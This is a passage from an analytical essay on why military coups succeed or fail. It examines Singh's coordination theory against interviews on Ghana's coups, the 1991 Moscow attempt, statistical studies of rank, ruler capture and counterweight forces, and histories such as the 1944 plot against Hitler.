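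Other attitudes also changed, possibly for reasons unrelated to radio. Before the coup, 51% of villagers said that if they were president they would give priority to matters such as health, education, farming and water, and 9% named peace and security. Afterwards, with the country divided by war, the figures were 67% and 14%, so most people still put everyday needs first. These figures cover all villagers and don't compare those with radios to those with flashlights, and the region was also suffering from drought and hunger.

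With only five villages in each group, one unusual village could affect the results considerably. The experiment also concerns a later stage than Singh's theory does, since the researchers questioned villagers far from the capital months after the coup had succeeded. The villagers' opinions could still affect whether the new rulers lasted, for instance if enough people were willing to protest, as in Boleslavsky and colleagues' model. But a colonel deciding on the first night whether to resist needs to know what other commanders will do, and he may follow a broadcast he dislikes and only half believes. A closer test would play an announcement to soldiers and ask whose orders they expected their colleagues to obey.

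## Interviews with participants: Ghana's coups and Moscow in 1991

Soldiers who have lived through a coup are best placed to say what soldiers expect of each other during one. Singh's 300 hours of interviews, most of them about Ghana, are the most direct evidence available for his claim that officers back the side they think will win. His book also has a chapter on the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev, in which the plotters lost despite having far more force than their opponents.

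### How Singh chose his cases and witnesses

Anderson counts ten coups and coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. According to Good Authority, Singh examines seven closely, including attempts from the top, middle and bottom of the army. Because he studies only one country, the army's traditions and many of the people stay the same while the plotters' rank and the outcome vary.

Singh's first case study is an odd choice. It is a 1975 self-coup in which General Acheampong, who already ruled Ghana, purged mid-level officers and concentrated power in his own hands. Rabinowitz objects in The Strategy Bridge that nearly all autocrats do such things. She adds that nobody would expect a purge to look like a battle or an election, so the case hardly tests Singh's theory against its rivals. Singh could answer that a purge also makes officers wonder whose orders their colleagues will obey, but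 the attempts to remove a sitting ruler are much better evidence.

Singh says in the podcast episode *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022) that he interviewed people for around six hours each and then spoke to others who knew them. At that rate, 300 hours of interviews would cover about 50 people. The interviewees included bystanders as well as participants, according to Australian Outlook's review of his book. Singh thinks he could conduct these interviews partly because people believed the era of coups was over.

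Singh's CV lists a research fellowship in 1999–2000 and a guest lecture at the University of Ghana in 2000, so he probably did much of the fieldwork around then. If so, his witnesses were describing events from 19 to 33 years earlier. Jerry Rawlings, who had taken power in two of the coups, was still president at the time, which gave his former opponents a reason to describe their choices as apolitical.

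An officer may remember for life how he escaped. Good Authority retells the story of Major Abubakar Sulemana, who sprained his ankle jumping out of a window in shorts to avoid being shot by Rawlings. But an officer is less likely to remember accurately whether, an hour before his escape, he had given the coup a 40% or a 60% chance. Once people know who won, the victory tends to seem more predictable than it was.

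Singh found memories of motive especially unreliable. Some plotters told him convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he then discovered that they had begun plotting years earlier. He says that even long interviews did not let him determine people's motives. Yet his theory relies on officers' claims that they joined the side that was starting to win, which are also claims about motive. These may deserve more trust because they are unflattering, but officers often made them sound better by saying that they put the country's stability before their own politics.

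The interviews also leave out participants who died. Ghana executed the two lieutenants behind the 1967 attempt, and in June 1979 soldiers shot the army commander and others who resisted them. People who wait to see which side is winning are less likely to be killed than people who fight regardless of the odds, so interviews with survivors probably make waiting look more common than it was.

### Four hours in April 1967

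The Legon Observer (1967), a fortnightly on national affairs, provides a useful check on such memories because it discussed one of these attempts in its issue of 28 April, 11 days afterwards. Officers had overthrown President Kwame Nkrumah in February 1966 and set up a junta, the National Liberation Council. On 17 April 1967, Lieutenant Sam Arthur led a detachment of a reconnaissance squadron from Ho, in eastern Ghana, to the capital, Accra, to overthrow the junta.

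Arthur largely copied his preparation from the men who had overthrown Nkrumah 14 months earlier. General Ankrah, the junta's chairman, explained that Arthur's plotters had hidden their march behind authorised troop movements. The Legon Observer pointed out that the earlier plotters had used the same cover, and that one of them had since described it in a book. The government had also made the plot easier, since General Emmanuel Kotoka, the head of the armed forces, went about with a single guard who was not always armed.

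Arthur announced on the radio at 6 a.m. that he had taken over the administration of the country, according to EAUMF's *NLC member Lt. Gen. Emmanuel Kotoka killed in coup attempt*. The Legon Observer describes most Ghanaians as "sitting on the fence" until 10 a.m., when Captain Sowu, from the same squadron as the plotters, announced that the attempt had failed. It accuses some soldiers of having stayed out of the way so that they could "fight on the victorious side when victory is assured". This account, by a writer with no theory of coordination to defend, is close to what officers told Singh more than three decades later.

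The magazine's evidence is also limited because its writers supported the junta, were angry about Kotoka's death and inferred what soldiers were thinking from their inaction. The soldiers may also have been confused or had no orders. The writers complained that Nkrumah had scattered units around the country, leaving them poorly placed to fight, and that nobody had changed this since.

Accounts of Kotoka's death conflict. EAUMF's later summary says Lieutenant Moses Yeboah and his men killed him "after heavy fighting". The Legon Observer says he was driven away in a truck and murdered, alone and undefended. Since accounts differ even on whether there was a gun battle, we should not expect much precision about what officers believed at 7 a.m.

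Singh argues that the attempt nearly succeeded because control of the radio created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from opposing it. Rabinowitz finds this an odd case to support the theory because, by Singh's own account, the attempt failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. This suggests to her that loyalty mattered more than the message.

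Both may be right, but about different people. The broadcast seems to have kept most of the army from acting, as the theory predicts. But when nearly everyone waits, a handful of determined officers on either side can settle the outcome by force. Coordination may therefore make the battle smaller without preventing it. This helps a small group of plotters, who no longer have to beat an army, but it also means that a small group of loyalists can beat them.

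Arthur's low rank probably made his claim harder to believe, and it gave senior officers little reason to want the claim to be true. Reuters reported that Arthur said he was discontented with the government and wanted to become the first lieutenant ever to lead a coup. Ankrah claimed afterwards that the plotters had meant to murder every officer ranked lieutenant-colonel or above. Ankrah had an interest in saying so, but any colonel who suspected it that morning had nothing to gain by joining.

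### Rawlings in 1979 and 1981

Ghana's next successful coup of the late 1970s came from much higher in the ranks. In July 1978, younger officers arrested Acheampong in a palace coup, and the deputy chief of defence staff, General Fred Akuffo, became head of state, according to Kawa's *The third Ghana coup, 1978*. Researchers compiling statistics on rank have to choose how to classify such cases, because this was a coup by top officers judging by who took over, but perhaps not by who made the arrest.

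Rawlings, an air force flight lieutenant, first tried to overthrow Akuffo on 15 May 1979. The newsletter Africa Confidential calls the attempt bungled. One officer died in a struggle, and the plotters held several hostages, including the British military attaché, before they surrendered.

The government then put Rawlings on trial, where people in the courtroom applauded as he described his disgust that no senior officer from the Acheampong government had been prosecuted for corruption. According to an extract in the Mail & Guardian from a book on the trial, his statements stirred the lower ranks, who freed him and the other accused from prison at midnight.

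Early on 4 June, Rawlings said on national radio that the soldiers had just got him out of his cell and that "the ranks have just taken over the destiny of this country" (quoted by allAfrica). He begged his fellow officers not to stand in the soldiers' way, saying that the men were full of hatred after years of suppression and that there would be bloodshed.

The broadcast asked officers to stand aside, which takes much less confidence in the coup's success than joining does. In the earlier example, an officer gains 1 by joining a winner, loses 3 by joining a loser and loses 2 by opposing a winner, so he needs to see a 50% chance of success before joining. Suppose an officer who stays at home gains nothing if the coup wins and loses only 1 if it fails. By the same formula, the required chance falls to 1/(0 + 1 + 2), or 33%. If the threat of violence raises the loss from opposing a winner to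 4, the required chance falls to 20%.

The army commander, Major-General Odartey Wellington, and a number of others died resisting the coup, while some senior officers supported it, according to Kawa's *The fourth Ghana coup, 1979*. The lower ranks made Rawlings chairman of their ruling council even though he was absent. The coup therefore succeeded through fighting as well as through its message.

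Rawlings handed power to an elected government that September and overthrew it on 31 December 1981. A January 1982 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, describes how the coup began. Men whom the army had earlier dismissed for bad behaviour had trained in Libya and come back with smuggled rifles. They drove around Burma Camp, a military base in Accra, calling for support, but got little response. They shot dead an officer who tried to reason with them.

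The soldiers' attitude changed several hours later, when word spread that Rawlings was behind the coup. The men of Burma Camp then joined, troops seized the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station, and the government collapsed without a struggle. In this account, the plotters took the radio station after the soldiers had changed their minds, which was the decisive moment, so it does not fit neatly with Singh's emphasis on broadcasts. The account is still a good match for the wider theory, because soldiers who had been unwilling to follow a few armed strangers could expect their comrades to follow a man who had already taken power once.

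### Why the Moscow plotters lost

The men who tried to remove Gorbachev from power in August 1991 headed the army, the police and the KGB, the Soviet security service. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. Rabinowitz calls this a least-likely case for Singh's theory. The plotters' force and rank suggested they would win quickly, so their defeat is stronger evidence for the theory than another failed coup by lieutenants would be.

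Singh's explanation, as Orbach summarises it, is that neither side could silence the other, but Yeltsin's side used the media better. His supporters used misinformation to convince the public, the army and the politicians that the plotters were decrepit old men without support, and that soldiers and officers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters began to believe that their troops would not obey. They cancelled the assault on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

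The Moscow plotters lost because of what they believed about undecided soldiers, whereas in Ghana the outcome depended on whether such soldiers believed the plotters. The Moscow plotters also had a reason not to test their belief by ordering an attack. If the troops had refused, everyone would have learned at once that the coup had lost. Calling off the attack avoided that but showed that the plotters doubted their own strength.

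The troops never received a final order to attack, so nobody knows whether they would have obeyed. Singh argues that Yeltsin's supporters bluffed a stronger opponent into giving up. But their claims about desertion may have exaggerated a real reluctance, and enough soldiers might have refused to fire on civilians defending an elected president. In that case, the election model explains the outcome about as well as Singh's argument does. The plotters may also have been unwilling to order a massacre, even if they thought they could carry one out. Records of what unit commanders had decided before they heard the claims about desertion would help to separate these explanations.

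The case is more damaging to the idea that a coup is a battle, at least if we measure strength by the number of soldiers each side commands on paper. Someone could defend the idea by counting only the troops who will follow orders, but they would then be accepting most of Singh's point, because whether soldiers follow an order depends partly on whether they expect other soldiers to.

### What preparation achieved

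The attempts differ so much that a simple ranking of their plans is impossible, but the main contrasts are clear enough.

| Attempt | Plotters' position | Preparation | What undecided people heard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accra, April 1967 | Lieutenants with part of a squadron | Cover copied from the 1966 coup | A lieutenant had taken over | Failed within hours |
| Accra, June 1979 | Ordinary soldiers and a flight lieutenant they had just freed | Little that Rawlings could have directed | The ranks had taken over and officers should not resist | Succeeded |
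| Accra, December 1981 | A few dismissed soldiers and a former head of state | Training and weapons from abroad | Rawlings was behind the coup | Succeeded |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Heads of the army, the police and the KGB | Yeltsin still able to reach the public | The plotters were old and losing their troops | Failed in three days |

In the coups of 1966 and 1967, both groups reached Accra by disguising their approach as an authorised movement, so the two come close to a comparison in which the plan stays the same. The 1966 coup, which included some 600 men from the northern town of Tamale alone, succeeded. The 1967 coup, led by a lieutenant with what the Legon Observer calls a scanty unit, failed. The magazine also describes the first coup as popular and the second as unpopular. These differences suggest that position and signal, rather than the plan, explain the outcomes, although plotters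 who could move 600 men without raising the alarm may also have been better organised in ways the magazine doesn't record.

Comparing Rawlings's two attempts in 1979 holds the leader constant. He chose the timing of the May attempt, and it failed. In June he succeeded, though he was in a cell until other people freed him. Better planning on his part cannot explain this change. His enemies had put him on trial, and the trial had made him famous and admired. Much of the difference is therefore due to chance and signal, as well as to position, since he now had more soldiers on his side.

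The plotters made serious errors even in the successful attempts. The 1981 group began by asking soldiers for support, but most ignored them, and when an officer objected, the group killed him. A competent government might have used those hours to arrest everyone involved. These coups are hard to reconcile with the view that a takeover needs a near-optimal plan in which every step works.

Preparation still mattered in a limited way. Arthur could not have announced anything if the police had stopped his column on the road, and the 1981 group would probably not have survived its first hours unarmed. Preparation gave both groups time in which others might come to believe in them, but it didn't create that belief. In 1981 the belief came from Rawlings's reputation, while Arthur's group never gained it in 1967.

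The Moscow attempt shows that plotters in the strongest possible position can still fail if they do badly enough on everything else. If Singh is right about why it failed, modest improvements might have been enough, since Yeltsin's side only had to persuade a few hesitant men that their orders would fail. Modest improvements could also have been enough in the 1967 attempt, which a few loyal officers ended. Plotters can get many details wrong and still succeed, as the successful coups show, but these two failures are consistent with the idea that details decide close contests.

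### Whether Ghana is a fair test

Orbach's main complaint about the case studies is that seven of the eight come from Ghana, and he suspects that Singh's conclusions reflect conditions there more than coups in general. According to figures Anderson quotes from the book, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, but Ghana was unusual in having ten in 15 years. Officers there knew from experience what a coup looked like, how long it lasted and what happened to people who backed the losing side, which probably made it easier to guess what their colleagues would do.

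This strengthens Anderson's objection that the social setting comes before the game. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Singh in effect replies that an officer who remembers a successful coup expects the next one to succeed, expects others to think the same, and worries less that it will start a civil war. An officer whose only memory is of something like Spain in 1936, when an unresolved coup led to years of fighting, may be more cautious.

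On this reply, the theory survives because the setting affects coups by shaping expectations, but the theory then predicts little until someone has described the setting. Rabinowitz suggests a test within Ghana. Several coups against Rawlings's junta failed in its early years, arguably because the junta was popular, and Singh does not examine them. If those plotters sent clear and credible messages and still lost, popularity would seem to matter more than Singh allows.

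A failed coup attempt in Togo, Ghana's neighbour, shows how a broadcast can fail. Ruth First (1970), in *The Barrel of a Gun*, describes how the lawyer Noel Kutuklui occupied the radio station in November 1966, called for demonstrations and claimed, apparently falsely, that the army backed him. The army cleared the demonstrators off the streets at gunpoint. Togo's army had only about 1,200 men, so its officers could quickly find out that the claim was untrue. First also gives much of the credit for defeating the plot to the French officers advising them.

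In March 1967, Brigadier Lansana, the commander of Sierra Leone's army, tried to seize power. He put the governor-general under house arrest and announced on the radio that "from now on the Army is in control". Several of his officers then arrested him and formed their own junta. The army did take control of the country, but Lansana lost command of it despite his rank, his troops and the broadcast.

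Such cases show why the role of signals is hard to judge. When plotters seize a radio station, they gain a way to send messages, but they also show that they have enough armed men to take a guarded building. The soldiers who joined Rawlings in 1981 and then captured the army headquarters both reduced the government's ability to fight and showed others that it was weak. Interviews can't easily separate the two effects, because either could lead an officer to say "I could see they were winning."

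Singh argues that some coups fail after a successful broadcast because the quality of the message matters as well as control of the transmitter. He cites Hugo Chávez's attempt against the Pérez government in Venezuela, which had wide support but failed, he argues, because the plotters' message was garbled. This is plausible, but the theory could become impossible to refute if researchers call a message poor because the coup failed. A fairer test would be to give transcripts of coup broadcasts to officers who don't know the outcomes and see whether the messages they find convincing came from the successful coups.

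## Statistical comparisons of successful and failed attempts

Interviews depend on what survivors remember, and most of Singh's come from one country. Studies that compare hundreds of attempts avoid both problems, but they can use only facts that can be established for nearly every attempt. So far these are mainly who led the coup, what forces protected the ruler and whether the plotters caught the ruler.

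### Success rates by rank

In Singh's data, generals usually lead coups from the top of the army. Colonels, lieutenant colonels and majors, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Captains, lieutenants, sergeants and ordinary soldiers lead them from the bottom. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, an article on Turkey's failed 2016 coup, gives Singh's success rate for each group.

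Albrecht and colleagues looked instead at whether the leaders already shared political power. Their "elite officers" include defence ministers, heads of the armed services and members of ruling juntas. They call all other military plotters "combat officers", even though some are generals.

| Study | Who led the attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Singh, 1950–2000 | Top of the army | Almost 70% |
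| Singh, 1950–2000 | Middle | Just over 40% |
| Singh, 1950–2000 | Bottom | Under 30% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 | Elite officers (191 attempts) | 76% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 | Combat officers (286 attempts) | 29% |

These differences are large. Someone who predicted that elite officers would succeed and combat officers would fail would have been right about 73% of the attempts in Albrecht and colleagues' data, compared with 52% for someone who predicted that every attempt would fail.

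Who leads coups also seems to explain most of the small regional differences in success. The expected rates below assume that each region's elite and combat officers succeeded at the same rates as their counterparts worldwide.

| Region | Share led by combat officers | Expected success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 66% | 45% | 46% |
| Americas | 58% | 49% | 50% |
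| Middle East and North Africa | 62% | 47% | 47% |
| Asia | 45% | 55% | 56% |
| Europe | 60% | 48% | 27% |

Outside Europe, which had only 15 attempts, the expected and actual success rates are within two percentage points of each other. Plotters in Asia succeeded more often than plotters in Africa, but more of them already belonged to the political elite, so we don't need to suppose that they planned better.

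Such figures may exaggerate the advantage of rank. Researchers identify a coup's leaders after they know how it ended, and lower-ranking plotters who succeed sometimes have a general as their public leader. Colonel Nasser led Egypt's 1952 coup, but General Naguib headed the new government at first. If the coup had failed, researchers might have classified it as an attempt by colonels. Generals may also be able to test support quietly and give up before they act openly, whereas a captain often has to move troops before finding out who will follow. If so, lists of coup attempts leave out more failures by generals than by captains.

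Elite officers often have an easier task, too. Albrecht and colleagues' examples of elite coups include Nasser's move against Naguib in 1954 and Hafez al-Assad's seizure of power in Syria in 1970. Both men already helped run the governments they took over.

Rank is also hard to classify. Albrecht and colleagues compared their data with De Bruin's, which record only military rank, for the 381 coups that appear in both. They found 49 combat-officer coups in which a general took part and 40 elite coups in which none did, so the two datasets classify almost a quarter of these coups differently. Egypt's 1952 coup counts as a combat-officer coup because Nasser led it from outside the political elite, even though General Naguib took part. Nasser was still a colonel in 1954 but belonged to the junta, so his second coup counts as an elite coup.

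Eschenauer-Engler and Herre classify the leaders of 474 coups as civilians or as junior, mid-ranking or senior officers. They try to allow for differences in how armies are organised, because a major may be one of hundreds in a large army but close to the top of an army with 1,200 men, like Togo's in 1966.

### Why rank helps

Generals can command units whose members know nothing of the plot, and they know how the government plans to defend itself. Both advantages come from their position. Generals may also prepare better, which is an advantage in planning.

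Singh puts most weight on credibility, which falls in the signal category. As Orbach summarises the argument, senior officers can use their connections and influence to control what others hear and convince them that the coup has already succeeded. Mitchell Sutton, reviewing Singh's book for Australian Outlook, objects that the statistical support rests on just two correlations, one with rank and one with the outcomes of earlier coups. The correlation with rank could simply reflect the greater force that senior officers command.

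Colonels and majors run the fighting units from day to day but succeed much less often than generals, so direct control of troops cannot explain the pattern on its own. Orbach's account of the February 1936 coup attempt in Japan shows how authority can matter separately from force. Lieutenants and captains occupied large parts of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers, but became almost paralysed whenever they met senior officers. They had enough weapons to resist those officers but were used to deferring to them.

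Better preparation may explain some of the generals' success, but much of it depends on their position. De Bruin points out, in a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, that plotters who can coordinate extensively in advance may not need to move troops and can just announce that they have taken power. Commanders in a unified army often meet without arousing suspicion, so they can coordinate in advance much more easily than a captain, who could not make up the difference just by planning more carefully.

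The 89 coups that the two datasets classify differently could help separate the effects of military rank and political power on success. Rank itself would seem to matter if generals outside the elite mostly succeeded, while access to political power would seem more important if lower-ranking members of the elite did better.

Plotters can also succeed without a place in the elite. Combat officers led 83 (36%) of the 229 successful coups in Albrecht and colleagues' data. Their attempts succeeded 29% of the time, which is a better guide than the overall rate to how ordinary plans fare without political power. That rate is probably still too high for someone outside the state, because these plotters were serving officers with weapons and often troops.

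### Capturing the ruler

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines whether plotters captured the ruler during a coup attempt. Matthews started from Powell and Thyne's list and removed a few self-coups and one duplicate or misplaced event. This left 387 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. Matthews then used news reports, biographies and histories to determine whether each ruler was captured. A ruler counted as captured if the plotters detained them at any point, even if the ruler later escaped, but not if the plotters only surrounded the building the ruler was in.

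Matthews used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The factors included whether a general led the coup, whether the country was a democracy, the size and funding of its army, its income and whether it had recently had a revolution. With the other factors at their median values, plotters had about an 84% chance of success if they captured the ruler and about a 25% chance if they did not.

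Capturing a ruler might help because a detained ruler can't give orders or rally supporters, and the plotters can make the captive tell others to stop resisting. In Mali in 2020, soldiers forced President Ibrahim Boubacar Keita to read his resignation on national television. Members of the National Guard protected foreign embassies but otherwise stayed passive. Capture is therefore partly a practical success, which counts toward the quality of the plan, and partly a signal that the government has lost.

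If capturing the ruler causes the difference in success, it is very useful but not essential, because plotters who fail to do it still have about a 25% chance. Coups would then resemble neither of the two invented five-part plans from the start of this discussion. If each part of those plans works half the time, the failure of one particular part lowers the chance of success from 60% to 56% when any one part is enough, and to zero when all five must work.

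Capture's own effect is probably smaller than the gap between 25% and 84%, however, because strong plotters are more likely both to catch the ruler and to win. Consider an invented case in which half of all groups are strong and half are weak, and capture makes no difference at all:

| Type of group | Chance of capturing the ruler | Chance of taking power |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 91% |
| Weak | 10% | 18% |

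Groups that captured the ruler would still succeed 84% of the time, and other groups 25%, because most groups that captured the ruler would be strong. Real groups probably don't divide so neatly into strong and weak. Matthews also accounts for one sign of strength, leadership by a general, so capture probably has some effect of its own.

Another difficulty is that Matthews counts a capture at any point in the attempt, so the plotters may have captured some rulers only after the rulers' own troops had deserted. In those cases the coup's success caused the capture.

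### Presidential guards and other counterweight forces

A presidential guard exists before a coup begins, so its presence can't be a result of how the coup is going. This makes it easier to interpret than the ruler's capture. The guards in Matthews's study were counterweights, forces outside the army's chain of command. The table gives the estimated chance that plotters captured the ruler.

| Coups | No presidential guard | Presidential guard |
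|---|---|---|
| All coups | 56% | 28% |
| Coups led by generals | 69% | 39% |

Combining these estimates with the earlier ones gives a rough idea of how much guards might help by preventing the ruler's capture. If capture has the full effect that Matthews's model suggests, having a guard lowers the plotters' chance of success from about 58% to 42%. If capture has no effect of its own, preventing it keeps the ruler safe but doesn't change the plotters' chance of success. The true benefit is probably somewhere in between.

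Matthews left out coups that happened while the ruler was abroad and coups that the guard itself joined. The second exclusion makes sense in a study of whether guards protect rulers from other people, but a ruler deciding whether to create a guard also has to consider the risk that its members will attempt a coup themselves.

In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin studied a wider range of counterweight forces, including secret police and militias. Using data from many countries and 16 case studies, De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), the data for De Bruin's later book cover 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 documents and other sources. Military strength does not seem to explain the result, because it correlated only weakly with coup success and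 with having counterweight forces.

The case studies, 12 of failed coups and four of successful ones, suggest why these forces help. De Bruin found that the forces worked mainly by giving some armed people a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard or militia may expect that, even if they support the coup, the new rulers will demote them or disband their unit. They therefore gain less than other soldiers from joining a winning coup, and need better odds before they will join.

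This resistance somewhat supports the view that coups are battles, but it doesn't refute Singh's theory. A guard that keeps firing may defeat the plotters by force, or it may show undecided officers that the coup has not yet succeeded. In De Bruin's account, counterweight forces are mainly an advantage of the ruler's position, because the ruler arranged the incentives before the plotters acted.

Matthews's results differ from De Bruin's in one respect. In a model of coup success with several factors, the number of counterweight forces had no statistically significant effect. But one of those factors was whether the plotters captured the ruler. If counterweight forces work partly by preventing capture, controlling for capture hides that part of their effect. The model also covered fewer coups because data on these forces were missing for some countries. The two findings are therefore compatible.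 Matthews concludes that the type of force may matter more than the number.

In the Dominican Republic's coup of April 1965, the plotters removed the ruler fairly easily, but that did not decide who would control the country. According to Matthews, about a thousand plotters arrested President Reid Cabral, and most military units stood by. Some members of the national police, which was supposed to counterbalance the army, joined the rebels, while others took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds. De Bruin cites the coup as one that escalated into civil war, unlike the country's bloodless coup of 1963.

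Jerg Gutmann, who worked with Gassebner and Voigt on predicting coups, says in a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) note on De Bruin's book that his own research gives him little confidence that counterweight forces prevent coups. De Bruin agrees that these forces do not reduce the number of attempts, which narrows their disagreement. Gutmann also asks how the results for coup success would change with other measures of counterweight forces.

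### How selection affects the comparisons

If all plotters waited until they had the same chance of success, elite and combat officers should succeed equally often. The gap between 76% and 29% rules out this version of the selection argument, which is the simplest one. But selection could still explain the gap if the two groups require different odds before they act.

If each group acts as soon as its chance of success reaches its launch threshold, and the success rates equal those thresholds, then combat officers value success about 2.4 times as much as they fear failure, while elite officers fear failure about 3.2 times as much as they value success. This could be true, since a captain can rise from obscurity to rule a country, whereas a defence minister has a great deal to lose and already has much of what a coup could bring. The difference in success rates may therefore partly reflect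 how cautious the two groups are, as well as how capable.

Selection can also hide an advantage of higher rank. Orbach describes two plots in Japan in the early 1930s in which mid-ranking officers gave up when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed ready to resist. Both coups would probably have failed if they had gone ahead. If mid-ranking officers elsewhere often give up in the same situation, the success rate for coups from the middle is higher than it would be if everyone who wanted to try did so.

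De Bruin found that governments with counterweight forces faced no fewer coup attempts, but that those attempts were less likely to succeed. The selection argument does not fit these findings well, because it predicts fewer attempts and an unchanged success rate. The findings are closer to Baker and colleagues' model, in which a government's strength affects who wins but not how many people try.

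One explanation is that counterweight forces also give soldiers a reason to act. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Soldiers may resent losing money and influence to a rival force and prefer to act before it becomes stronger. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin's book finds this increase after rulers create popular militias and intelligence services, but no statistically significant effect from new presidential guards or militarised police. De Bruin acknowledges that the data can't rule out the possibility that rulers already at risk of a coup are the ones who create new forces.

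Powell's 2012 study, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, reached a more favourable conclusion about prevention. Like Zhu, Powell analysed attempts and outcomes together, using worldwide data from 1961 to 2000. He expected rival forces to make coups harder to organise, and generous funding to make soldiers less willing to rebel but better able to win if they did. The findings suggest that both strategies are effective.

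Some of the disagreement may come from treating all plotters alike. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that in the Middle East and North Africa, the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite or combat officers are behind it. A counterweight force might deter one group and provoke the other, so an average across both would show little change.

Rulers also choose when to create counterweight forces. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their security forces when the army may retaliate, and treats timing as essential. If only secure rulers can do this safely, counterweight forces will appear more effective than they are, because those rulers were already hard to overthrow. The forces will appear less effective than they are if threatened rulers are more likely to take the risk.

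Matthews considered a similar problem with presidential guards. If plotters who face a guard go ahead only when they have some other advantage, such as an ally inside the palace, comparing attempts would understate how much protection a guard gives. Matthews tried to correct for this with a two-stage model of attempts and captures, and reports that the main results held in nearly all of the study's additional checks. This is some reassurance about the results on guards, but it doesn't show how well the plotters had planned.

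### The missing measure of preparation

None of these studies measures preparation directly, which is the central gap in the statistical evidence. Matthews uses leadership by a general as a proxy for the quality of the plan, reasoning that generals have better resources and personnel. This measure rates a careless general's plan above a careful captain's. It also doesn't separate the quality of the plan from the plotters' positions, so it can't show whether a better plan would have helped plotters in the same positions.

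Capture is a closer measure of how good the plan was, since it records whether one part of the plan worked. But capture depends on position and luck as well as planning. A careless plan can succeed where a careful one fails, because of chance details such as where the ruler slept that night or whether anyone was guarding the gate.

Albrecht and colleagues intend their dataset to include the organisational and material resources that plotters used, along with the level of violence. The resource data may come closest to measuring preparation, but it would still be hard to separate preparation from the resources plotters already had, since a division commander has thousands of soldiers before doing any planning.

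A direct measure of planning might record how long the plotters prepared, how many commanders they had recruited and whether they had a fallback if their first move failed. Researchers would need to judge these things without knowing who won, which would be difficult because the sources depend on the outcome. A failed coup may lead to a trial that documents the plotters' mistakes, while successful plotters can write memoirs that emphasize their foresight. Researchers who relied on such sources could conclude that better planning leads to success even if it doesn't.

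The number of coups also limits what such a study could find. If researchers could divide the roughly 490 attempts since 1950 into equal groups of careful and careless ones with similar leaders, they would have about a four in five chance of detecting a 13-percentage-point difference in success rates, but only about a one in five chance of detecting a five-point difference. They would probably miss the tiny gain from perfecting a plan that needs only one of its parts to work. But they would almost certainly detect the gain if every part had to work, so that better planning raised the chance of success from 2% to 46%.

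## Case histories that test the theory, from 1944 to 2026

No dataset yet measures how well coup plotters prepared, but histories of individual attempts often describe it. The eight attempts discussed here, from Berlin in 1944 to Niger in 2026, include careful and careless plotters. Three of the eight succeeded, but this share doesn't indicate how often coups succeed in general, because it depends on which cases were chosen.

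A small set of cases can still refute a general claim. One coup that succeeded without careful planning refutes the claim that coups need it, and one that failed after a convincing announcement of victory refutes the claim that signalling is enough. A careful plot that failed refutes neither, since planning could be necessary without being sufficient. Eight cases can't refute weaker claims, such as that planning usually helps.

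### Berlin, July 1944

The July 1944 plot against Hitler had the longest preparation of the eight. Some German officers had discussed a coup since 1938. Valkyrie was an official plan for using the home army against unrest inside Germany. From the summer of 1943, a group around General Friedrich Olbricht and Claus von Stauffenberg adapted it to put themselves in control of the state.

On 20 July 1944 Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia but only wounded him. Someone had interrupted Stauffenberg beforehand, so he used only half his explosive, and another officer probably moved the bag behind a heavy table support. The news that reached Berlin was unclear, and Olbricht held back the main orders for about three hours.

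Some units obeyed the orders. Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion sealed off the government quarter, believing that Hitler was dead. Remer then went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who put him on the telephone to Hitler. Remer recognised the voice and turned his battalion against the plotters. German radio announced that evening that Hitler was alive. In Paris, the plotters' allies arrested more than a thousand SS and security men, but the German commander in the west refused to go on once he knew Hitler had survived.

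The same officers obeyed when they thought Hitler was dead and stopped when they learned otherwise, much as coordination theory predicts. The message that he was dead failed because it was false and a telephone call could disprove it. After a year of work, the plan still depended on his death. The plotters had not agreed what to do if the bomb went off and Hitler survived, so they lost hours deciding.

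Historians disagree about whether the coup would have succeeded if Hitler had died. In Orbach's account, officers on both sides thought soldiers would not follow the plot while Hitler lived, which suggests that his death would have removed the main obstacle. But the SS and the Nazi party would still have been there, and General Fromm, who commanded the home army, might not have joined. If the coup would have failed anyway, the bomb's position under the table mattered less than it seems to.

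### Saigon in 1960 and Dacca in 1975

In November 1960 Colonel Nguyen Chanh Thi and Lieutenant Colonel Vuong Van Dong led paratroopers against South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. They took the army headquarters, the airport and the radio station and surrounded the palace, which made it look as if they had won.

But Diem's guards held the palace, and he could still reach commanders outside the city. The rebels stopped to negotiate, and Diem offered reforms while loyal troops drove towards the capital. Those troops defeated the rebels the next day. The commanders who sent help had heard two contradictory claims about who was in charge, and Diem's was more credible because he was clearly alive and free.

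Accounts differ on whether the rebels wanted to remove Diem or only to make him change his government. If they wanted only reform, negotiating served their purpose and was not a blunder, and the case is a weaker test of whether signals are enough to win power.

Senior generals overthrew Diem in November 1963. They had won over most of the commanders near Saigon before they acted, and the United States had let them know it would not oppose them. Diem again called for help, but almost none came. The generals had prepared better than the paratroopers, but they also ranked higher, so the comparison can't show which advantage explains their success.

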